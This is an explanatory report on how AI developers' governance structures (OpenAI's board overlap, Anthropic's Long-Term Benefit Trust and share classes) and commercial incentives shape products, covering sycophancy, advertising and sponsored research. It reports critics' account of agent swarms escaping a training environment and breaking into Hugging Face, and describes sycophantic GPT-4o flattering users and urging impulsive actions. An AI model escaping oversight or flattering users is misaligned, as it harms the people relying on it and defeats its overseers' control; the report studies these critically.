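Around the first anniversary of the memorandum, critics of the restructuring published the *OpenAI Report Card*, which grades the company on its obligations. They had complained to Bonta in a May 2026 letter that the board structure lacked "sufficient safeguards to preserve independent oversight". The report card is advocacy, so each claim needs checking against the memorandum's terms, OpenAI's statements and the dates.

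| Critics' claim | Check | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only two of the Foundation's 11 directors stay off the board of the business | Fried also describes an almost complete overlap, and two is the minimum in the memorandum | Sound |
| OpenAI met that minimum "at the last minute" | Paul Christiano joined on 9 September 2026, nearly seven weeks before the deadline | Exaggerated |
| OpenAI dropped safety from its mission during the restructuring | The mission line in its tax return lost the word, but the exact date is unknown, and the Charter and the memorandum still cover safety | Partly right |
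| OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since then | Two of the four, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, closed in 2024 | Wrong on timing |
| Directors held personal stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI | The critics cite evidence from *Musk v. Altman* | Shows conflicts of interest, but not by itself a breach |

The critics' strongest point is the overlap between the boards. If the Foundation had to decide whether to replace the directors of the business, nine of its 11 directors would be voting on their own jobs. The two directors who joined in July 2026, the financial executives David Vélez and Robin Vince, also sit on both boards. OpenAI could correctly reply that shared directors know the business well and that the attorneys general accepted the arrangement. The critics' judgment that OpenAI met the minimum requirements "but not the intent" is reasonable, though the officials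 who negotiated those requirements are partly to blame for how low they are.

They treat the appointment of Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, as a public relations move during an uproar over safety. His vote counts the same whatever OpenAI's motive was. But he and Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, cannot outvote nine colleagues.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the critics, a swarm of agents had escaped from a training environment undetected, shortly after OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team. The Safety and Security Committee's power to halt releases is little use against a model that escapes before anyone has proposed releasing it. But the committee also oversees how OpenAI develops its models, which raises the question of what it knew about the training environment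 and whether it had asked for changes. Bonta's office is investigating.

OpenAI responded by disclosing other incidents and urging California's governor to support stronger rules, including shutdown controls and independent audits. This is some evidence of good faith, but the company's own reforms remain voluntary. Safety failures are also not unique to OpenAI's structure. On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer law, demanded documents about safety incidents from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

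The conflicts of interest have received less attention than the missing word "safely", but they may matter more. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held personal stakes. The critics count more than $2 billion in Altman's stakes across about nine companies that deal with OpenAI. Such a contract may still be good for OpenAI, but an investigator would need to know whether the people with stakes stayed out of the decision and whether the price was fair. This matters legally because Delaware law protects a director's balancing decision only if she has no personal interest in it.

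### Anthropic's Trust and its founders' share

Anthropic has no nonprofit parent. Its main safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The Trust and the founders each hold one special share (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The table shows all five classes of stock in Anthropic's registration statement.

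| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public and the founders | One per share, but at most 49.9% of the total while Class F exists | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company that the seven founders own (one share) | 50.1% on general matters, including the directors whom the Trust does not choose | No |
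| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |

Together, the Trust and the founders can choose every director. Public shareholders have real influence only if most of the founders cannot agree, because the founders' votes are then split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. This arrangement prevents a buyer from taking control by offering small shareholders a high price, which is one route to amoral drift. It does not protect the mission from the founders, who have pledged to give away 80% of their equity but will keep their votes when they do. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Dario Amodei also holds the votes of two charities that own shares.

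The founders' share ends once the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days. The board will then divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, so a hostile shareholder could not replace all the elected directors at once. The Trust's share has no expiry date, and the Trust will become the strongest single power over the board.

Trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms, but they must consult the directors and the chief executive about appointments. Most trusts have named beneficiaries who can sue if the trustees neglect them, but this one exists for a purpose, and humanity as a whole cannot sue. In 2023, three lawyers who had advised on the Trust's design wrote on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that its enforcers were the company and groups of large, long-standing shareholders. The trustees could request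 information, but Anthropic could withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' secrets. The Trust is open to the same objection as the balancing duty, that its enforcers have money in the company.

People have argued for years about who can overrule the Trust. Under the 2023 terms, a large enough majority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that Anthropic had never shown that the Trust could do anything shareholders disliked. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* noted that a charter from that period also required at least 75% of the board to approve changes to the Trust.

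Much of the dispute persisted because Anthropic kept the trust agreement private. As late as 7 October 2026, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, had to guess how shareholders might dissolve the Trust, because the certificate contained no way to do it without the trustees' consent. Less than three weeks later, securities law led Anthropic to publish the agreement with its registration statement, a disclosure critics had sought since 2023.

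Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new terms to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and he expects the founders to run the company largely as they wish until enough of them leave. If he is right, the power to override the trustees has moved from outside investors to insiders. Anthropic's staff may care more about the mission than a pension fund does, but they also tend to own equity. Employees who join a competitor lose their Class E shares and the votes attached to them, even if they resigned over safety. OpenAI's employees, who also had equity, were decisive in reversing the board's dismissal of Altman.

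The Trust's record so far is thin. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust made up a majority of the board, but the majority lasted about five weeks. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston pointed out that when Jay Kreps, one of those directors, stepped down in May, the board was left with three directors appointed by the Trust and three elected by shareholders. Amodei, the chief executive, could break a tie, which gave his side the advantage. The trustees had still not filled the seat in early October, though no investor had forced them to give up the majority.

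The trustees' expertise is another weakness. At the time of the filing, they were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was empty. All four are serious people with little reason to flatter Anthropic, but none made a career in AI safety research. Mowshowitz calls the Trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

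There is no public example of the Trust stopping a profitable act. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is the company's best evidence that it will put a principle above a customer, but Amodei led that decision, and no public record shows that the trustees required it. They could hardly have required it directly, because the registration statement denies the Trust any authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. The Trust's power is to choose and remove the directors who supervise those decisions.

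Anthropic has been a listed company only since November 2026, too short a time to judge how the arrangement works under public ownership. Because the Trust controls the board, Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from having the independent nominating and governance committee that most listed companies need. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on that committee.

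Investors may also use contracts to put pressure on a developer without needing any votes. Rijo found that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. If directors delayed a model for safety reasons and Anthropic missed a target as a result, it could lose funding as well as sales.

### What the Public Benefit Fund commits Anthropic to

In October 2026 Anthropic announced a fund to hold some of its shares for public purposes, such as donations to nonprofits or payments to people whose jobs AI disrupts. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the fund starts with 5% of the company's shares. The board may add 2% "for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline".

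That wording allows two calculations. If each step is half of the original baseline, a company that starts at a value of 100 reaches its steps at 150, 200 and 250. If the steps compound, each is 50% above the last, so they fall at 150, 225 and about 338. When the company doubles in value, the fund would hold 9% on the first calculation, because the company has reached two steps, and 7% on the second, because it has reached only one.

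| Company's value compared with the baseline | Fund's share if steps do not compound | Fund's share if steps compound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 times | 7% | 7% |
| 2 times | 9% | 7% |
| 3 times | 13% | 9% |
| 10 times | 41% | 15% |

The phrase "above a set baseline" fits the first calculation slightly better. All these figures depend on the board adding the shares every time, but it has discretion, so the fund could stay at 5% after a doubling. A journalist who reports that the fund "will" grow to 9% is assuming both which calculation Anthropic intends and that the board will add the shares.

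The five questions also show that the fund is harder to hold to its purpose than a charity. Anthropic set it up as a wholly owned company, which it said would make it easier to switch between different kinds of giving. A state attorney general can act if a charity misuses its assets, but this fund's shares still belong to Anthropic, through a subsidiary, until the fund gives them away. Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports the company's estimate that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good, a total that also includes pledges by founders and employees. In a few years, the most useful way to judge the fund will be by how much it has paid out, and to whom.

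### Alphabet as a conventional comparison

Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, has none of these safeguards. Its directors answer to shareholders, and the company can change Google DeepMind's promise to build AI responsibly. Google's old motto, "Don't Be Evil", appeared in its 2004 prospectus but was never legally binding. The Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, until Google ended the talks in 2021.

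Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each, so they can resist impatient investors much as Anthropic's founders can. Such control is common in the industry. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Founder control protects whatever the founders want, whether or not that includes a public purpose.

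A conventional company can act on principle for as long as its managers choose to, but no one can compel it to continue. Google, for example, left the Pentagon's drone contest after an ethics review, even though it had already deleted its rule against weapons. Nobody outside the company could have sued to keep that rule in place.

### Whether any of these structures resists money

In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque compared the three developers to see whether their legal forms affect what they do. She concluded that all of them "ultimately move to the beat of the market". Part of her evidence is that companies with very different structures have converged. Each of OpenAI's two restructurings brought it closer to its rivals. She also points to the cost of AI, which developers have to cover whatever their legal form. Anthropic, for example, had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on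 revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

Those figures show why developers are under pressure, but a company that is short of money can still refuse some of it. Lévesque's claim that developers resolve "any tensions" in favour of financial interest is too strong. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, Google left the drone contest, and OpenAI kept its nonprofit in control despite having wanted to end that control. A narrower version of her claim is consistent with these examples, because a legal safeguard clearly contributed only in OpenAI's case. Anthropic's refusal came from its chief executive, and Google turned down a contract despite having the weakest legal commitment of the three. SoftBank invested in OpenAI anyway, so the concession may have cost the company little money.

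Defenders of mission-protecting structures reply that Lévesque sets the wrong standard. If safety and profit go together, as Anthropic's founders believe, a board can make mostly profitable decisions without betraying its mission. The lawyers who helped design Anthropic's Trust also called it "a kind of modest experiment", which is a much weaker claim than saying it will overcome financial pressure.

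Fried and Reiter argue instead that guardians with too much power can damage the mission they protect. Their example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and states withdrew pension money from Unilever. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights. Unilever later separated from its ice cream business.

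Gioino reports that Unilever's market value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion in the months after the announcement. The ice cream dispute cannot explain all of that fall, because Unilever also upset investors in January 2022 by bidding for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business. The better evidence for Fried and Reiter's argument is that the directors lost on the issue they had fought over. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the directors who dismissed Altman over their doubts about him lost their seats and he kept his job.

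For that reason, Fried preferred Anthropic's structure when he spoke to Gioino in June 2026, before the company published its new terms. At that time, a large majority of investors could dismiss the trustees, and he expected the threat of dismissal to stop the trustees from going too far. He admitted that nobody had tested this. Such a threat would protect investors, but it would be a problem for anyone who relies on the Trust, because they could not tell whether the trustees were avoiding fights they might lose or had no power at all.

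Fried and Reiter's warning also rests on very few cases. Gioino counts only three companies that have ever given mission guardians power over investors. That count depends on the definition of a guardian, since foundations have controlled some large companies for decades through shares with extra votes. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, for example, controls the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk this way. It also owns a large economic stake in the company, so it bears some of the financial cost of its decisions, as the OpenAI Foundation does and Anthropic's trustees do not.

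## Checking what the product is trained and sold to do

The charters, trusts and agreements that protect a developer's stated goal don't specify how to train a chatbot, so a developer can leave its mission unchanged, comply with every legal safeguard and still release a product that works against the mission. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged such behaviour.

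An investigator therefore has to infer the product's operative objective, meaning what the developer in fact rewards.

### Inferring the operative objective

1. Read the developer's published behaviour specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude. It is still a stated goal, but it is detailed enough to check a product against.
2. Identify the training signals, meaning the scores that training pushes the model to raise, and find out how much each one counts. Companies seldom publish these weights, and the most useful disclosures tend to come after something has gone wrong.
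3. Find the launch metrics. Some results persuade managers to release a new version, and others can stop a release. The second list is often shorter.
4. See what staff are rewarded for, including team targets, promotions and who gets more people and time.
5. Test the product on requests where the stated goal and revenue conflict.

A product's stated goal and its revenue rarely conflict in ordinary requests, so the test needs requests where they do. Someone testing the tutoring chatbot could pose as a pupil with homework due in an hour and see whether it gives the solution. She could also describe the same quarrel from each side in separate chats to check whether the chatbot agrees with the user both times.

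*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 leading models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. It used only posts where the forum's users had voted that the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models told these posters in 51% of cases that they were not at fault.

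Such a test reveals a tendency but not its cause. A model may flatter people because its developer wants them to come back, or because the people who rated its answers preferred agreement. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator needs evidence about training, launch decisions and staff.

### How weights decide an answer

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, and its developer then trains it to answer well. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains the model on examples of ideal responses, then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the company scores them with reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec, and whether users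 like it. Because people cannot rate millions of answers, developers commonly train a second model to predict the ratings people would give.

In an invented example, a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and answers are scored for accuracy and approval. An accurate answer scores 0.90 for accuracy and 0.60 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.60 and 0.75. Which answer scores higher overall depends on how the two signals are weighted.

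| Weights | Accurate answer | Flattering answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy 0.8, approval 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.60 = **0.84** | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.63 |
| Accuracy 0.3, approval 0.7 | 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.69 | 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.75 = **0.705** |

Both developers could truthfully say that they train for accuracy and user satisfaction, but one would get a model that advises honestly and the other a model that flatters. The flattering answer scores higher once approval carries more than two thirds of the weight. The margin is very small, but training repeats the comparison across many prompts and pushes the model the same way each time.

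The balance can also shift without anyone deciding that accuracy matters less. Suppose a developer gives accuracy and approval equal weight, then adds a second approval signal with the same weight as each of the others. Accuracy's share of the total falls from a half to a third, the point at which the two answers tie.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a similar case. Its April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter users whether or not they deserve it.

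The new version generally did well on OpenAI's standard sets of questions, and people seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users and compare the results. Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do with the model. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers did report that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but managers went with the good test results over that impression, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

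The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a full return to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that "we focused too much on short-term feedback". It published the fuller account on 2 May, promising to test for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

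For the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that the April version of ChatGPT, known internally as HH, stood out in A/B tests because users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. Return rate had become an important measure for the team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT.

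OpenAI had already listed "usage patterns" among its A/B metrics, and the reporting mainly adds that the pattern that counted was return visits. Neither account suggests that OpenAI trained the model directly on return visits. But if a company repeatedly picks the version people return to most, return visits will shape the product, whatever its training signals were.

The two accounts differ on the warnings. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told the reporters that the Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss that problem. If they are right, managers had a more specific warning than OpenAI acknowledged.

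The rollback was also less complete than it sounded. OpenAI described the restored version, from March, as more balanced, but Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and the March version was one of those updates. GPT-4o remained the default until August, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, which was less validating.

According to four employees, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025 over "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". He said the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. This is the best evidence that competition shaped what OpenAI's product staff were told to achieve. But it dates from six months after the April launch, so it does not establish why managers chose HH.

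By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful death lawsuits. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, filed theirs that August. PolitiFact quotes court records of a reply ChatGPT sent him seven months before his death, which ended "Still listening. Still your friend." The records are good evidence of what the chatbot wrote. The reply came before the April update, so the update cannot have caused it. The claim that OpenAI's choices caused his death is an allegation, and testing it would require evidence about how the company trained and monitored the earlier versions.

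### What flattery does to people who like it

The best recent experimental evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), which reports five preregistered studies with 3,075 people in total. In the largest, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to one of four groups for three weeks. Three groups discussed personal matters every other day with a chatbot that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging, and the fourth had no chatbot. All three chatbots had the same instructions on tone and style, and differed only in how they were told to respond to people's views.

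By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group, though they spent just as much time with others. The researchers attributed part of the difference to how people compared the chatbot with the humans in their lives. The neutral group felt better understood by those humans than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, but in the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13.

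The difference in satisfaction is small and self-reported, and the researchers had listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, so the result needs to be replicated. The findings on preference matter more. In a separate study, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. People who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. In another study, people rated the sycophantic chatbot's practical information no higher than the neutral one's. A developer that chose a model by user preference would therefore have picked the sycophantic one without improving the quality of its information.

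Cheng and colleagues had similarly found that, after a single conversation, people liked a chatbot more even though it benefited them less. Of 800 people who discussed a conflict from their own lives, those who used a sycophantic chatbot felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its responses 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use it again.

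However, in an extra study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more. The results may differ because the studies used different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared the sycophantic chatbot with one that declined to endorse what the user had done or, in their hypothetical cases, sided against the user, while Ibrahim and colleagues compared it with a neutral one. Some of the effect Cheng and colleagues found may therefore have come from the benefit of honest disagreement rather than the harm of flattery, but a developer that trains for approval still gives up that benefit.

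### Advertising, subscriptions and usage fees

How a developer earns money affects which conversations it wants people to have. Suppose the tutoring chatbot can explain a method in five messages or stretch the explanation over fifteen, and each message costs the company 0.2 cents in computing. The numbers are invented.

| Source of revenue | Profit on 5 messages | Profit on 15 messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
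| One ad every five messages, at 2 cents an ad | 1 cent | 3 cents |
| Flat monthly subscription | −1 cent | −3 cents |
| Usage fee of 0.5 cents a message | 1.5 cents | 4.5 cents |

A company that sells advertising or charges by usage earns more from longer sessions. Subscribers have already paid, so their extra messages only add to the company's costs, and the company does best if they get what they need quickly and renew. It can still profit from flattering them if that makes them more likely to renew.

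OpenAI announced its move into advertising in January 2026. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) set limits before the first ad appeared. OpenAI would label ads, keep them separate from answers, and not let them influence those answers. Advertisers would not see conversations, and users would always have an ad-free paid tier available. OpenAI also wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". While testing ads, it would show none to users it believed to be under 18, and none near sensitive or regulated topics "like health, mental health or politics".

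The ad test began in the United States on 9 February, for adults on the free tier and on Go, a cheap subscription. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company picks ads based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads they have responded to. In March it reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" but did not specify the metrics.

The ad business has grown fast. Ad revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by 31 August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. But ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, so ads earned less than a dollar a year per user, while a Go subscriber in the United States pays $96 a year. For now, OpenAI has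 more to gain from turning free users into subscribers than from showing them a few more ads, though it also has a lot of room to earn more from ads.

In April, OpenAI stopped automatically blocking ChatGPT ads near medical, legal and financial advice, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. It changed its eligibility rules four times between March and August. SE Ranking, a marketing software company, found ads on 28.69% of the commercial healthcare prompts it tried. TechWyse's *OpenAI Opens ChatGPT Ads to Some Health and Finance Advertisers* reported that health and finance advertisers still needed manual approval, that legal services could not advertise, and that even approved ads could not run beside sensitive conversations. In October, OpenAI said its safeguards help keep ads out of "emotionally vulnerable" contexts, according to *OpenAI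 Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

Allowing ads near some health topics weakens the January rule, because an ad for a clinic could violate that rule but comply with the current one. This does not break a promise, since OpenAI had attached the rule to its test, which it said would expand.

The promise about time spent has a larger gap, because it does not cover how often people return. HH reportedly did better on that measure, which was also the basis of the October 2025 target. OpenAI could keep the promise as written and still choose whichever model brings in the most daily users.

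**Whether ads affect answers.** NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* objects that users cannot audit OpenAI's promise that ads do not affect answers without access to its training data and methods. Outsiders can still check part of it by asking the same model the same shopping questions from accounts with and without ads, and counting how often the answers recommend companies that advertise. This comparison would miss any change that OpenAI made for all users at once, so they would also need answers saved from before February 2026.

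Anthropic has promised that "Claude will remain ad-free". Its *Claude is a space to think* argues that even ads kept separate from a chatbot's responses would give a company a reason to get people to spend more time and return more often, although the most useful conversation may be short. It also predicts that advertising incentives tend to expand once introduced. ChatGPT's ads have expanded to more countries, formats and subjects, which fits that prediction, though OpenAI has kept its ad-free tiers.

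Anthropic has a commercial interest in the argument. It advertised its promise not to run ads during the Super Bowl, and Altman called the campaign "dishonest", according to The AI Track's *OpenAI Officially Introduces Ads in ChatGPT*. The promise also costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, because most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by usage. Usage fees also reward long sessions, so Anthropic still has a reason to want more use without ads, though business customers limit the problem because they watch their bills and may notice waste. Anthropic can also rewrite the published post that contains the promise.

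### What staff are rewarded for

Employees who want a safer product usually have to persuade colleagues who have other targets. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on matters such as fairness, privacy and safety in AI companies. More than 120 of the studies mention that companies often give this work lower priority than other AI development. Staff described small teams, short deadlines and resistance from managers when their work would cost money or delay a launch.

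Many of them respond by making a business case for addressing an ethical concern. They argue that the work will protect the company's reputation and long-term profit, that customers are asking for it, or that regulators will require it. Some also try to make the work cheaper. These arguments can succeed, and in some companies, work on explaining a model's decisions gained support only after customers asked for it.

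The drawback is that this approach gives employees no way to argue for a concern that has no business case. An employee at the tutoring company could warn that parents will cancel when their children fail exams, but only if parents are likely to connect the failure with the chatbot. Several studies in the review caution that relying on profit turns responsible AI into a branding exercise, in which companies adopt ethical practices only where they suit the business.

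Recent studies show signs of progress, including more specialised jobs and routine checks, and some employees now have formal targets for documenting a model's performance. Most of the reviewed research consists of interviews, and only two of the 161 papers reported controlled experiments, so the review is better evidence of how staff experience their companies than of how products turn out. Five of its nine authors work at Microsoft Research, which makes its unflattering findings about the industry somewhat more credible.

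Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 981 people who used ChatGPT for a month and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not prove that heavy use caused the harm, since unhappy people may use chatbots more. OpenAI's safety researchers considered nudging people to take a break during very long sessions, but they were unsure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small. The idea lapsed for months, until reports emerged of how badly some users had suffered. It is hard to make a commercial case for a feature that shortens sessions before harm becomes public.

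### The case for trusting users

Developers have a good reply to much of this. People know what they wanted from a conversation, and a company that ignored their reactions would have to guess what that was. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the New York Times that the company watches whether users return because their return shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". On this view, people will lose trust in a product that harms them and eventually stop using it.

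The April episode partly supports the reply. Users complained at once, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days, faster than a regulator could have acted. Competition can also favour quality. According to PPC Land, OpenAI declared a "code red" in December 2025 and postponed advertising so that it could improve ChatGPT's core functions.

But people have to notice a harm before it damages a company's reputation. The April version praised obviously bad ideas, which made it easy to mock, while the March version was milder and stayed in use. The people who benefit least from a flattering chatbot may also defend it most strongly. Fortune (2026) reported that users protested when OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, partly because they found its successor cold. OpenAI went ahead anyway, which counts in its favour, though only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used the old model daily.

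Approval is most reliable when users can soon check an answer and will suffer the consequences if it is wrong. A programmer can see within minutes whether code runs. A pupil may not discover until the exam that she has learned nothing, and if a chatbot talks someone out of apologising to a friend, that person may never find out that the advice was bad. Whether willingness to pay proves a benefit is a separate question that depends on some of the same conditions.

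Developers could train for results instead. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that people say they want accurate and honest AI but reward agreement in the moment. Kazeev and Phan would choose a measure of success in advance, such as judging a business plan by whether the business survives. They also warn that a model trained only on results might learn to deceive people for their own good. A tutoring chatbot could raise test scores by telling a struggling pupil that she is nearly top of the class. They therefore hold that no improvement in results can justify dishonesty.

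## Checking who paid for the evidence of benefit

Judging a product by its results requires measuring them, and good measurement costs money. If the company behind the tutoring chatbot wants to prove that pupils learn from it, the company itself will probably pay for the trial. Sponsored research tends to reach conclusions that suit the sponsor, a pattern known as the funding effect. This can happen without anyone lying, so checking for faked data will usually miss it.

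### How a sponsor can shape honest research

A sponsor's influence can begin with the choice of question. The tutoring company could pay for a study of whether pupils finish their homework sooner, and never pay for one on whether they can do the sums alone. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* a study in which Facebook argued that users were more responsible for polarisation than its algorithm was. Such research can be correct and still draw attention away from the product's design.

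Choosing which researchers to fund can have the same effect. Suppose ten researchers test pupils straight after a session, when the chatbot looks good, and another ten test them a month later, when it does not. If the company funds only the first ten, they can run more studies, hire more assistants and win more promotions. Within a few years most published studies will favour the chatbot, even though no researcher has changed their methods or views. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this "industrial selection".

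Technology companies also control the data. Researchers in Social Science One, a data-sharing programme with Facebook, waited almost two years for their data. They had published several papers before they learned that the data lacked nearly half of the users whose political preferences were known. There is no sign that Facebook did this on purpose, but outsiders had nothing to check the data against. Chatbot researchers likewise depend on developers for usage records, and often for access to the model itself.

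Companies can withhold results they dislike. Leaked documents showed that Meta, which owns Instagram, had studied the app's harm to teenagers' mental health without publishing the work. The best-known dispute in AI concerns Timnit Gebru, who left Google in 2020 after managers asked her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models. The paper was later published. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google said she resigned.

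The result also depends on what the AI is compared with, since a chatbot that works better than no help at all may work less well than a textbook. Companies can also set different standards of proof for favorable and unfavorable findings. Researchers use a p-value, the chance of seeing a result at least as large if there were no real effect, and usually want it below 0.05. Meta's researchers accepted anything below 0.1 as evidence that Facebook improved well-being. In a joint study with academics of the 2020 US election, leaving the platform appeared to cut votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, with a p-value of 0.015. After correcting for the number of outcomes tested, the researchers got a p-value of 0.076 and treated the result as not significant. The correction is good practice, but the worry is that a possible harm had to pass a stricter test than a benefit.

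Bak-Coleman and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate how influence works, and most come from social media, so the cases don't show how common that influence is. They also note that Meta has named more than 1,000 people it has funded, while only 472 papers by independent academics acknowledge its money. This may indicate poor disclosure, but the two figures can't show how much, because one person may write five papers and another none.

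### What medicine has measured

Medical researchers have measured the funding effect better than anyone else, because most clinical trials name their funders and many test similar drugs in similar ways. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that these researchers compare industry-sponsored trials with the rest, treating industry money as if it were the drug being tested.

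The standard reference is a 2017 review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. It combined 75 studies covering more than 8,000 trials. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that a treatment worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. At the larger ratio, if 60 of every 100 independent studies favoured a drug, about 80 of every 100 sponsored studies would.

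Sponsored studies did no worse on most of the usual quality checks, and slightly better on keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received the drug. But their conclusions matched their results less often, so someone checking a sponsored study should read the results before the conclusion. The evidence on harms is less settled. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* says that Cochrane's earlier review found sponsored studies less likely to report harms, but the 2017 estimate was too imprecise to confirm this.

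Some of the difference may not come from bias, since companies prefer to pay for trials of drugs they already expect to work. How much control a company has over a trial may also matter. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 sponsored trials and found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those funded by industry alone, compared with 80% of those that also had other funders. The analysis had no independent trials for comparison, so it does not measure the full effect of industry funding.

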